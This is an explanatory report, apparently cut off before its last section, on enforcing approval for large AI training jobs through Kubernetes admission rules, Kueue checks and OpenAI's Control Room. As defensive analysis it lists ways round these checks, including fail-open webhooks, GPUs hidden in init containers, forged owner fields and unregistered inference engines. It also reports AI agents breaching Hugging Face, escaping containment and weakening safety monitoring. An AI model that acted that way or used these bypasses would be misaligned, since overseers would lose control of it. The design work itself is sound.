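# Enforcing approval requirements for large AI training jobs at the cluster scheduler

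## What a cluster scheduler does and why approvals could be enforced there

AI companies train their large models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of computers connected by one fast network. Most of these computers contain several accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as GPUs or TPUs. Many teams share a cluster, so software called the cluster scheduler decides which jobs run, when, and on which machines. A job can be anything from a ten-minute test to a training run of several months. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the services that store a cluster's settings and control its machines.

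Nearly every training run passes through the scheduler before it reaches the chips, so the scheduler is an obvious place to enforce rules about training. Suppose a developer requires three of five named people to approve any run above a certain size before it starts. This is called quorum approval, or m-of-n approval, because at least m of n named people must agree. Staff who respect the rule will follow it without enforcement, but it constrains anyone else only if the cluster refuses to run jobs that lack the approvals.

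### From a command to running chips

A researcher who wants 4,000 GPUs for six weeks writes a job manifest, a file that states what the job will run, on what data, with how many accelerators and for how long. Most clusters require the file to name only a packaged program and an amount of hardware, so it can leave out the data and the purpose. The researcher then runs a command that sends the file to the control plane.

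The next steps differ between schedulers. In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on clusters, requests go to a program called the API server. The server first identifies the sender from a certificate, password or token, and rejects the request with error 401 if it cannot. It then checks the sender's name, the action and the object against its policies, and returns error 403 if no policy allows the request. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user called Bob can read one project's records but cannot change them or read another project's.

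Neither is much use for enforcing approvals. The permission check can bar Bob from starting jobs altogether, but it cannot distinguish a job on eight GPUs from one on 4,000. Administrators can also install several permission modules side by side, and a request proceeds if any one of them allows it, so a new check might change nothing if an older module already allows the request.

Admission control, which comes next, suits approvals better. It accepts, changes or rejects a request before the cluster acts on it. It can read the whole request, including the number of chips, and any single module can reject it. iximiuz Labs' *Kubernetes*, a tutorial on this stage, describes two passes. Modules in the first may alter the request, for example by filling in missing limits, and modules in the second only accept or reject the result. A company can add its own rules, either by writing them in a form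 that the API server evaluates itself or by having the server send each request to an outside service and wait for a decision. Software that checks each request against written rules and returns allow or deny is called a policy engine. For approvals, the rule could simply look up the job's ID in a register and deny the request if the signatures are missing.

The API server can be set to refuse requests when the outside service is down (failing closed) or to let them through (failing open). Failing closed is the safe setting for an approval rule. But iximiuz Labs warns that an over-broad check of this type can cause cluster outages when it stops responding, and engineers who have lived through such an outage will be tempted to let it fail open. Admission control also acts only on new and changed objects, so jobs already running when a company introduces a rule will keep running.

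After a job passes admission, the API server stores it as a record in its database, and other components have to act on that record before the job starts. The tutorial's practice environment lacks those components, so accepted work never starts.

On a busy cluster the job then joins a queue. Kueue, an add-on for Kubernetes, holds it until there is room under the team's quota, a cap on the resources that a user, team or project may hold or consume. Verda's *Job queueing (Kueue)*, the manual of a company that rents out GPU clusters, explains that the job stays suspended until then and that none of its pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) exist yet. According to Red Hat's *Kueue*, operators can also require other checks, including external approvals. If a job is refused at this point, it stays in the queue without an error message. A queue suits human approval rather well because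 it can hold a job for three days while the approvers read the paperwork. An admission check has to finish within seconds, so it can only look up approvals that people gave earlier.

Kueue leaves the choice of machines to a Kubernetes component called kube-scheduler, which handles only placement. A cluster scheduler in the broad sense also includes the queue and the admission checks. A pod waits if no machine has enough free accelerators. According to CoreWeave's *Kueue*, large training jobs often need all their capacity at once before they can start. Withholding some of the chips can therefore block the whole job, though a determined researcher could resubmit it in smaller pieces.

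Finally, an agent program on each chosen machine receives the order, reserves the accelerators, downloads the packaged program and starts it. The agent can still refuse the job before starting it. It rejects work if the chips are not free, and operators can configure machines to reject packages without a valid signature. Machines can also supply attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or software about what code they have loaded, and a company could make the release of chips conditional on it. Once the code is running, staff can only stop the job or discover it later through compute accounting, which means recording what jobs consumed and comparing that with what people approved.

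A launch-time check is any control that can refuse a job before it receives accelerators. Each stage of a job's path offers one, but most are in the control plane. Someone with an administrator's login on the machines themselves could bypass those by starting a program on the chips directly, without sending the API server a request it could reject.

### Approval and enforcement

An approval rule sets out who has to agree to a training job and what they are agreeing to, while enforcement determines what the cluster does with a job that lacks that agreement. A company can easily have one without the other. Its policy may require three signatures for large runs while its cluster accepts any job from anyone with an account. Or a quota may reliably stop a 4,000-GPU job even though nobody has looked at what the job is for.

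To enforce approvals, the cluster needs a record of each approval that software can check, such as a digital signature on the job's manifest. Under OpenAI's Control Room, for instance, research jobs need a job ID and an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Developers will usually want such a rule to cover only large jobs, which requires estimating each job's total training compute before it starts. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Developers will also want a way to override the rule in emergencies, which engineers call break-glass access, with the understanding that someone logs and reviews each use.

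Enforcement does not improve the quality of approvals. The cluster will run an approved job even if the approvers misunderstood it or all report to the person who wants it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts training-run sign-offs and compute allocation among the high-stakes decisions in which developers should disclose any involvement of AI models. Such involvement also matters for quorums, because five approvers provide less independent review if the same model wrote all their assessments.

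### The insider concern

The argument for enforcing approvals at the scheduler rests mainly on the risk from insiders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this argument in detail. It examines what a few people could do if they controlled the training of future AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

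They could gain a model with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve the company or the public while working for somebody else. The loyalty could spread to later models. In the paper's scenario, a chief executive who has replaced employees with obedient AI systems orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it, and so on, until armed forces deploy systems with the same hidden loyalty. They could also gain a model without guardrails, which would help its owners with hacking or political strategy while everyone else had a restricted version or nothing. According to the paper, any fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) could produce such a model, and technical staff fine-tune models routinely.

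Most of their proposals apply outside the cluster. They say developers should write rules against assisting coups into the documents that govern how models behave. Auditors, ideally from outside the company, should search models for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data, the code and its edit history. Different teams should handle different stages of development, several people should review all the code, and someone should take a digital fingerprint of the model right after training so that later tampering can be detected. These safeguards have to work even against the most senior executives.

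Two further proposals, both from Forethought, bear directly on the scheduler. One is that developers share information about who uses AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. The other is that compute-intensive projects "could require sign-off from more people" and receive a deeper review, because large amounts of compute bring a greater risk of loyalties that others cannot detect. Checking for sign-off when a job is launched would be one way to enforce this requirement.

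A common-sense objection is that a big run is hard to hide from colleagues. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks while other teams wait for them, and somebody has to repair the machines that break. Forethought conceded in April 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult at that time, given the technical work involved. Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, likewise thinks the task is probably too hard for one researcher without substantial help from AI. He adds that the researcher would have to instruct that AI in more or less plain language, so the company could catch the attempt by monitoring chat logs. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that defenders can make use of the fact that every secret loyalty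 has a specific beneficiary.

The objection is strong when a junior researcher attempts a large secret run, but much weaker when an insider alters an approved run, say by secretly adding data to it. That need not take any additional chips, and colleagues would see nothing unusual on the cluster. The objection also offers little reassurance about executives. Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and state actors, partly because senior people can bypass security and monitoring requirements, and AI may replace the colleagues who might have noticed something. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service.

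A launch-time check would be most useful against unapproved runs. Colleagues' vigilance already helps catch these, but the check would act before the first chip starts rather than weeks into training. It would do little against altered runs unless it also verified the code and data.

### Three requirements for an enforcement point

The classic test for a mechanism of this kind comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the central threat a malicious user with legitimate access. Designers at the time had assumed a benign environment, and their controls were there to contain accidents and errors. The study's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with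 a list of what its user may do. An "external authority" decides what goes on the list and the mechanism only applies it, which is the split between approval and enforcement again. Anderson set three requirements:

- The mechanism is always invoked.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first requirement is stricter than it sounds. Anderson reasoned that if operators suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. If a training cluster exempted maintenance jobs, any software that can submit them would have to meet those requirements too.

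Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, though, the program had to call on the operating system, and most of that ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. One could reply that the operating system was itself the mechanism. But it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it. (A failed break-in would have proved little either way. In Anderson's view it leaves the security of the system simply unknown.)

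The requirements rest on assumptions, including that users are correctly identified and the site is physically protected. Anderson also saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. This is a problem for a company with a working cluster, which would have to add its approval check to a scheduler that other people designed for other purposes.

Each of the following cases has to meet these three requirements. For a training cluster, "always invoked" means that there is no other way to reach accelerators, whether by direct login, through an older cluster or with a cloud account. Tampering includes editing the rules or the list of approvers, and changing the check so that jobs are allowed instead of blocked when it fails. The size requirement is the hardest for a modern scheduler to meet, because schedulers are large programs that change constantly. A company could get closer to meeting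 it by putting the approval check in a small separate program and configuring the machines to release accelerators only with that program's signature.

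## OpenAI's Control Room: research jobs that need an approved safety case and a job ID

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI described a system that withholds model output from research jobs without a valid authorisation. *Control Room* presents it as a central system for tracking model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and stopping them quickly. OpenAI built it mainly out of concern about its models, some of which had taken unauthorised actions during testing. Much of the same machinery could also be used against dishonest staff, because a cluster that can cut off a misbehaving model can also cut off a job that nobody approved.

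### How a job gets permission and loses it

Control Room works through the inference engine, the software that loads a trained model onto accelerators and produces its output. Inference means running a model without changing it, but a good deal of training also needs the engine. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The engine generates those attempts, so without it the model soon has nothing to learn from.

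A research job goes through these steps:

1. The team ties its workload to an approved safety case.
2. The workload requests a job ID at launch.
3. It sends that ID with each request to the inference engine.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised, and refuses the request if it is not.

OpenAI also uses Control Room to stop jobs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, OpenAI uses other models to monitor the reasoning and actions of the models in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, these monitors raise an alert or pause the job. To pause a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, and the engine then rejects the job's next request for output.

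Unlike a Kubernetes admission check, Control Room's check repeats for as long as the job needs model output, so OpenAI can withdraw the job's permission during a run, for example in the fifth week of six.

OpenAI put the check in the shared engine, which many projects depend on, so it covers all of them, including projects whose authors have never heard of Control Room. A check in the researchers' own code would be less reliable, because researchers rewrite that code all the time, and anyone who can edit it can delete the check or forget to copy it into a new project. Putting the check in the engine also prevents an AI agent that can edit only its own experiment's code from removing it.

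OpenAI says a job can keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds after a decision to halt it. 凤凰网 attributes the delay to a cache in the authorisation step, which stores a recent authorisation for a short time so that the engine can reuse it. An RL run can send a huge number of requests, and querying Control Room for each one would slow the run and put a heavy load on a central service. But if someone cancels the job just after the engine has stored an authorisation, the job keeps getting output until that authorisation expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants stops to take effect immediately.

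Thirty-five seconds hardly matters in a training run that lasts weeks, but an AI agent can do a lot in that time. At 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, one copy of a model could write another 1,750 tokens, enough for a fair number of commands, and an RL run may have thousands of copies working at once. OpenAI's figure also refers to model output. A program the model has already started may keep running without further output, so something else would have to shut it down.

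Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all the requests it covers until it is working again. An attacker therefore can't run an unapproved job just by crashing Control Room. However, an outage would halt frontier research across the company. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which should make outages rarer.

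None of this affects an engine that lacks the check, so OpenAI also sweeps its infrastructure for engines running without Control Room. Free inference engines such as vLLM are easy to download, and an old copy of OpenAI's own engine might work just as well for an insider. But a sweep can only find an engine that is already running, so it could miss a short job that finishes between sweeps. It will also miss engines on an older cluster if that cluster is left out of the sweep.

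Accounts of Control Room's coverage differ slightly. OpenAI writes that Control Room connects "every research inference workload", including data processing and agentic sampling, in which a model acts over many steps to produce material for training or evaluation. 凤凰网 reports that the fail-closed mechanism covers all research on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. Control Room may already track every such workload but so far block by default only in frontier work. If so, an insider could avoid the block by starting from a slightly older model. OpenAI's customer-facing models run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model out of service.

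### The incident that led to automatic stops

OpenAI had relied on people to stop dangerous jobs, and it tightened the rules in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately suspended frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

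The company also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The August statement doesn't mention a technical lock on any of the paused work. It doesn't suggest that anyone ignored the pause, but the instruction itself may have been the only barrier to doing so.

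The new alert system similarly relied on people. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

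On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. An alert went out at 10:02 and staff acknowledged it at 10:05, but they did not stop the job until 12:34 and had to do it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they stopped the job about two hours late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October.

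Staff had reacted within three minutes, and most of the two and a half hours passed between the acknowledgement and the stop. A louder alarm would therefore have changed little. Control Room's 35-second limit would not have helped on its own either, because it runs only from the moment someone decides to stop the job.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September provide for an automatic pause only if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule would not have stopped the job on 20 September either. The job needed a stop triggered by the alert itself, which OpenAI has since introduced for this situation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI has reason to keep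 the automatic stop, since its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that models it had set to attack its own containment found new paths to the internet.

When a false alarm automatically stops a large run, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle while someone investigates. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all misbehaviour of the known kinds, but such monitors usually raise more false alarms. In August, the teams had half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause. An automatic stop halts the run before anyone investigates, and researchers who lose a day's work to false alarms will want the alert threshold raised.

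### Who approves a safety case

A job ID is only as reliable as the approval it depends on. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, set out how the company thinks that approval should work. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the process in detail.

The safety case has to cover three technical matters: how the developers train the model to behave as intended, how they contain it and how they monitor it. For training, the guidelines call for both automated and human reviews of the data. Developers should also use AI agents to find and repair flawed RL tasks that a model could exploit for high scores, and watch for signs that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

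Another member of staff then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

This is close to n-of-n approval, in which everyone has to agree, but a veto rule works differently from a signature rule when somebody doesn't respond. If the chief scientist is travelling and has not read the case, a rule that requires every signature blocks the run until she returns, whereas a rule that only lets her object might allow it to go ahead. Control Room has to treat a safety case as either approved or not, so OpenAI has to decide whether silence counts as approval.

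The dissent report is probably the best part of the process. Without it, busy executives might see only the argument written by the team that wants the run. The report does less to counter the reviewers' own interests. The head of research may want the run more than anyone, and all the named reviewers work for the company. Forethought wanted safeguards that hold even against the most senior executives. Individual vetoes offer decent protection against a reckless team or a single reckless executive, but none if the reviewers all agree to a reckless run.

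Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. A senior leader is personally accountable for each run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

Nearly all of this concerns the behaviour of models. The dangers described do not include a researcher quietly planting data in an approved run, although the data reviews could expose the attempt. The guidelines also require unalterable records of the models' interactions during RL training, evaluation and internal use, which would help anyone investigating a suspicious run later.

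Control Room is particularly well suited to the guideline that OpenAI should immediately start pausing all affected training if someone discovers a problem that may invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole. Since every job is tied to a safety case, the company could look up the jobs that depend on the flawed case and cancel them together. Under the August arrangements, staff had to work through the workloads one by one.

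OpenAI has only proposed the dissent report, the vetoes and the pause for unacknowledged alerts. In September it wrote that safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it was still writing the framework and could not yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. 卜 reports that the company was putting the guidelines into practice internally and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

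By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It was also using Control Room and training without a live internet connection, but immediate stops were still a goal. Some jobs may therefore have IDs based on safety cases that fall well short of OpenAI's own standard.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

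An RL run can hardly avoid the check because it needs a constant supply of model output, but a pretraining run can. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model predicts each next token in existing text, and the software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error between the prediction and the actual token. The text already contains the correct answers, so the model does not have to generate anything. The training program does the calculations on the accelerators itself, without an inference engine, so a check inside the engine cannot stop it.

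Most pretraining projects use an engine for supporting work. Teams run models to filter or rewrite the training text, which would fall under the data processing that OpenAI lists, and they test the new model at intervals. Losing the engine would inconvenience an honest team, but an insider could use a dataset that colleagues had already prepared, skip the tests, and still train the model.

OpenAI ends its list of covered workloads with "and more", so it may have some other control over pretraining. But all the examples it lists are uses of inference, and the September guidelines on safety cases concern frontier RL. On this evidence, Control Room's check does not cover the main calculation in pretraining.

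Colleagues would probably notice a secret full-scale pretraining run, so fine-tuning is more worrying. Fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of example answers uses essentially the same calculation as pretraining and also needs no engine. The job can be far smaller, sometimes taking a few hours on a few machines. Forethought feared that this type of run could remove a model's guardrails, and someone with access to the weights and some accelerators could complete it without sending Control Room any requests.

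Using the new model would be harder, because it needs an inference engine to produce anything and OpenAI's engines require a valid job ID. The researcher could run the model under the ID of an approved job, start an unregistered engine and hope that the sweeps miss it, or smuggle the weights out of the company. The researcher could also add a few lines to the training program so that it generates text itself, which would be slow, but a search for inference engines might miss it. The researcher could be caught doing any of these, so Control Room gives some protection even against training that it cannot block. An insider who needs RL faces the job ID check from the start of training.

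In Anderson's terms, the mechanism is invoked nearly every time a model produces output, but not every time someone changes a model. Closing that gap would require a check on the use of accelerators, which pretraining and fine-tuning both need. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says the company manages its research workloads with Kubernetes and has admission policies there. Those policies could reject any job that requests accelerators without a valid job ID. To withdraw an approval later, OpenAI would also need a way to make the scheduler shut down running jobs.

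### Permissions and thresholds

Anderson also required the mechanism to be tamper-proof. Control Room responds to crude interference by refusing requests, but a change made with a valid login may not look like interference. Someone with the right permissions might mark a safety case as approved, issue an ID for their own job, or extend the cache's lifetime so that a cancelled job keeps running for hours. The engineers who maintain the inference engine are also well placed to tamper with the check, because it is part of their software. So are AI agents with similar access, some of which have already weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. 凤凰网's account of Control Room does not name the people who can change it or give the number who must agree to a change. Outsiders would need both details to judge how well the system protects against insiders.

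That account mentions no compute threshold either. OpenAI's August monitoring rules depended on the model's abilities and the kind of work. They required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Under rules like these, a fairly small experiment with a powerful model can need more supervision than a large run with a weak one.

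One reason to limit monitoring is the compute it uses. OpenAI put this at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company had not said what share of its total compute this covers. Looking up a job ID uses almost no compute, so a developer could check the approval of every job even if it had only enough compute to monitor some of them.

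A check that applies to jobs of every size would also stop anyone from avoiding review by splitting a large run into small jobs. But senior leaders cannot review a separate safety case for each ten-minute test, so in practice one case would have to cover many jobs. A researcher could then attach an unrelated job to an approved case, and the engine would treat that job as authorised unless the ID were bound to particular code and data.

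## Kubernetes: admission rules, quotas and external approval checks for GPU jobs

Pretraining and fine-tuning can avoid Control Room's check, but both need accelerators. A company that runs its cluster on Kubernetes can build a check on accelerator use largely from standard parts. OpenAI has used Kubernetes for years, and its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes clusters of 7,500 machines that supported large models such as GPT-3 as well as small experiments.

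By June 2024 OpenAI had the two components of an approval check, admission policies and multi-person approval, but had apparently not combined them. Its admission policies limited the privileges and network access of containers, which are packaged programs that run in isolation from one another. OpenAI also required several people to approve access to stored model weights and changes to the code that configures the clusters. Access to sensitive resources expired unless renewed. The company's account of these measures does not mention approval for launching a training job.

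In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reduced standing privileges (permissions that an account holds all the time) in its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This should reduce the number of people and programs that can interfere with a launch-time check.

### The path of a request

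A request to start a job passes through authentication, authorisation, mutating admission, schema validation, validating admission and storage, in that order. Modules can change the request during mutating admission but can only accept or reject it during validating admission. Schema validation checks the form of the request, such as whether the field for the number of pods contains a number.

iximiuz Labs also lists a decoding step before mutating admission, in which the server turns the text into a structured object and fills in default values. A rule can therefore rely on some fields that the researcher left blank.

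An approval check should run during validating admission. If it ran earlier, it might let through an eight-GPU job that another module then enlarged. In the official Kubernetes documentation, *Dynamic Admission Control* recommends validating checks for any policy that must be enforced on the final version of an object.

### Rules inside and outside the API server

Kubernetes has a built-in policy engine, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which has been stable since version 1.30. Administrators write its rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for expressions such as "the number of copies is at most five", and the API server evaluates them itself. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a rule can read the submitted object, the previous version if someone is changing an existing object, the sender's name and groups, and the object's namespace (a section of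 the cluster that usually belongs to one team or project). It can also check whether the sender has a particular permission and read "parameter" objects that an administrator has chosen in advance. But a rule cannot call another program or search the rest of the cluster.

Gatekeeper and Kyverno are open-source policy engines that run as separate programs. Both receive requests through webhooks, which the guide *Admission webhooks* describes. The API server sends each matching request to the engine's web address and waits for an answer. Both engines can look up other objects in the cluster and call outside services, so either could query a company's approval database directly.

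The drawback is that a separate program can stop working while the API server keeps running. The server waits ten seconds for a response by default, and administrators can set the limit anywhere from one to 30 seconds. If no response arrives in time, a setting called failurePolicy determines whether the server rejects the request (`Fail`) or skips the check (`Ignore`). Under `Ignore`, an insider who could crash the program, or overload it until it missed the deadline, could launch jobs without approval.

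Kubernetes defaults to `Fail`, but policy engines can ship with a different setting. Gatekeeper's standard installation has traditionally used `Ignore`. Kyverno's *Dynamic Webhook Configurations*, which covers the old version 1.5, describes a switch that turns off automatic configuration and leaves a webhook that fails open for every type of object. A company should therefore check the setting on its own cluster, and again after each upgrade.

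ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has the same setting, but there it covers mistakes in the rule, such as an expression that refers to a missing field, because the check doesn't rely on an outside program that could be down. If the API server goes down, nobody can submit a job.

The built-in engine is probably the better choice for an approval rule if the company can copy its approvals into the cluster. But CEL has no function for verifying digital signatures, so a separate program would have to verify each approval's signature before adding the approval to the list.

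Administrators can also disable either type of check without changing the rule. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy does nothing until a second object, called a binding, applies it to some part of the cluster. The binding also determines whether a violation blocks the request, triggers a warning to the user, or is only recorded in the audit log. Administrators can restrict a webhook to objects with a certain label, but Kubernetes advises against this for mandatory checks because users label their own objects and could use the labels to skip the check.

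The documentation includes a condition for emergencies that skips a webhook for any user with a permission named "breakglass". The condition does not require the user to give a reason or get a colleague's agreement, so the company would have to arrange any review itself.

### A rule for jobs above 512 GPUs

Suppose a company requires approval for any job that uses more than 512 GPUs at once. It keeps its approvals in a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that stores pairs of text entries. Each pair here consists of an approval reference and the number of GPUs that the approvers allowed. The core of the rule could look like this:

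```yaml
variables:
- name: gpus
  expression: >-
    object.spec.parallelism *
    object.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c,
      has(c.resources.limits) && 'nvidia.com/gpu' in c.resources.limits
      ? int(c.resources.limits['nvidia.com/gpu']) : 0).sum()
- name: ref
  expression: >-
    has(object.metadata.annotations) &&
    'example.com/approval' in object.metadata.annotations
    ? object.metadata.annotations['example.com/approval'] : 'none'
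validations:
- expression: >-
    variables.gpus <= 512 ||
    (variables.ref in params.data &&
     variables.gpus <= int(params.data[variables.ref]))
  message: "Jobs above 512 GPUs need a valid approval reference."
```

The variable `gpus` is the number of pods that run at the same time multiplied by the number of GPUs in each pod. The variable `ref` holds the approval reference from the job's annotations, which are free-text notes attached to an object. The last expression accepts the job if it is small enough, or if the reference is on the list and the job uses no more than the approved number of GPUs.

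Suppose a researcher submits a job with 500 pods of eight GPUs each, 4,000 GPUs in total. If the job carries the reference "run-0142" and the list allows 4,096 GPUs for that reference, the API server accepts it. If the job lacks the reference, the researcher gets the error message. If the whole list is missing, the outcome depends on a binding setting, which the company should set to `Deny`.

The lookup matters because a researcher can write anything in an annotation. The Kubernetes documentation describes a similar feature for checking container images, where a user can attach a "break-glass" note that Kubernetes does not verify. A rule that only required some reference would accept any text, including an invented reference such as "run-9999".

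Even with the lookup, this short rule can be bypassed. It counts GPUs only in a pod's main containers, but init containers, which run before the main ones, can request GPUs too. Someone could put the whole training run in an init container and the rule would count zero GPUs. Kubernetes' own sample policy against privileged containers checks main, init and temporary "ephemeral" containers. The rule also has to cover updates, because a researcher can submit a small job and later raise the number of pods. And it doesn't stop anyone from using "run-0142" for a different job, or for three jobs at once. The company could add the researcher's name and an expiry date to each approval, but only a link to the job's code and data would show that the approved work is what runs.

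### Why the rule cannot sit on single pods

Checking individual pods would not catch large jobs, because a pod runs on one machine, and a typical GPU machine has eight GPUs. The 4,000-GPU job would reach the check as 500 separate pods requesting eight GPUs each, and a limit of 512 per pod would never block anything. A limit below eight would require approval for ordinary tests on a single machine. A CEL rule cannot add up the pods' requests, because it cannot look up the other 499 pods in the cluster.

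The check therefore belongs on the object that describes the whole job, though the type of object varies. A JobSet, for example, groups several Jobs into one piece of work, so it could contain ten Jobs of 400 GPUs each. Each Job would pass the rule above, so the company would need another rule that adds up the GPUs across the JobSet.

A rule on pods is still useful because researchers who can create pods directly could avoid the job rule by submitting 500 pods themselves or by using a Deployment, the object Kubernetes normally uses to keep a web service running. A pod rule could stop this by accepting GPU pods only from the account of the Kubernetes component that turns Jobs into pods.

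Checking who sent a request is safer than checking the owner stated in a pod or job. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* gives a sample rule that rejects Jobs and JobSets without a queue label. It exempts any Job that lists a JobSet as its owner, because the JobSet has already passed the check. But the owner is a line in the Job's own manifest, so a dishonest researcher could write it by hand to get the exemption. The sample works well for catching honest mistakes, which is probably its purpose.

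None of these rules prevents a researcher from submitting ten Jobs that look unrelated, each using 400 GPUs. Programs in separate Jobs can exchange data over the cluster's network and train a single model. To catch this, the cluster has to count the GPUs a researcher already holds as well as those they are requesting.

### Quotas

Kubernetes has a built-in cap, ResourceQuota, on the total resources that pods in a namespace can request. Its admission module is on by default but has no effect until an administrator sets a limit. A company could cap each project's namespace at 512 GPUs and raise the cap only for an approved run. Splitting a run into smaller jobs in the same namespace would not get around the cap.

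A researcher with access to ten namespaces, though, could combine ten quotas. Once the company has raised a project's limit to 4,096, any job in that namespace can use the added capacity, including an unapproved one. A quota works best together with the approval rule, which checks each job separately and cannot limit their total size.

ResourceQuota also acts too late to reject the job as a whole. The API server accepts the 500-pod job, then refuses the pods that exceed the quota. With a limit of 512 GPUs, the first 64 pods can start and hold their GPUs while they wait for the other 436, which will never be created.

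### Holding a job in Kueue

Kueue decides whether to admit the whole job before Kubernetes creates any pods. According to Kueue's *Admission*, Kueue first reserves part of the queue's quota for the job, then waits for any extra checks, called AdmissionChecks, that administrators have attached to the queue. A separate program called a controller decides the result of each check. Kueue's built-in checks cover matters such as whether a cloud provider can supply more machines. A company that wants human approval has to write its own controller to look up the approval and report the result to Kueue.

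Kueue's *Admission Check* defines four states that a check can have:

- Pending: the controller has not finished, so the job waits.
- Ready: the check has passed. Kueue admits the job when all its checks are Ready.
- Retry: the job cannot pass yet. Kueue releases its quota and tries again later.
- Rejected: Kueue releases the quota and deactivates the job until someone reactivates it.

If the controller is missing or inactive, Kueue marks the whole queue as inactive. This prevents large jobs from starting unchecked, but it also blocks small jobs in the queue. The company could give small jobs a separate queue without the check, provided that queue's quota is too small for a large run.

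If a controller sets an admitted job's check to Retry or Rejected, even after the job has started, Kueue evicts the job, stopping its pods and freeing their GPUs. Kueue's original design proposal listed this among its goals. Such a check could stop a pretraining run whose approval the company has withdrawn, which Control Room apparently cannot do. However, adding a new check to a queue does not evict jobs that Kueue has already admitted.

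Kueue reserves quota before it runs the checks, so a 4,000-GPU job that waits three days for signatures holds 4,000 GPUs' worth of quota that no one else can use. The controller can avoid this by returning Retry until the approval arrives. It can also set a delay before each new attempt, which is four minutes in the documentation's example.

A neater solution is to hold the job before it reserves anything. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* describes an annotation that keeps a job out of the quota stage while the annotation lists any "gates". Users can add gates only when they create the job, but can remove them later. A mutating rule could add an approval gate to every large job. The company would also need a validating rule that lets only the approval service remove the gate, since otherwise a researcher with permission to edit the job could delete it.

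AdmissionChecks also depend on permissions. Each check's result is a field in the status of Kueue's record of the job, and any account that can write to that field could mark the check as Ready.

### Jobs that skip the queue

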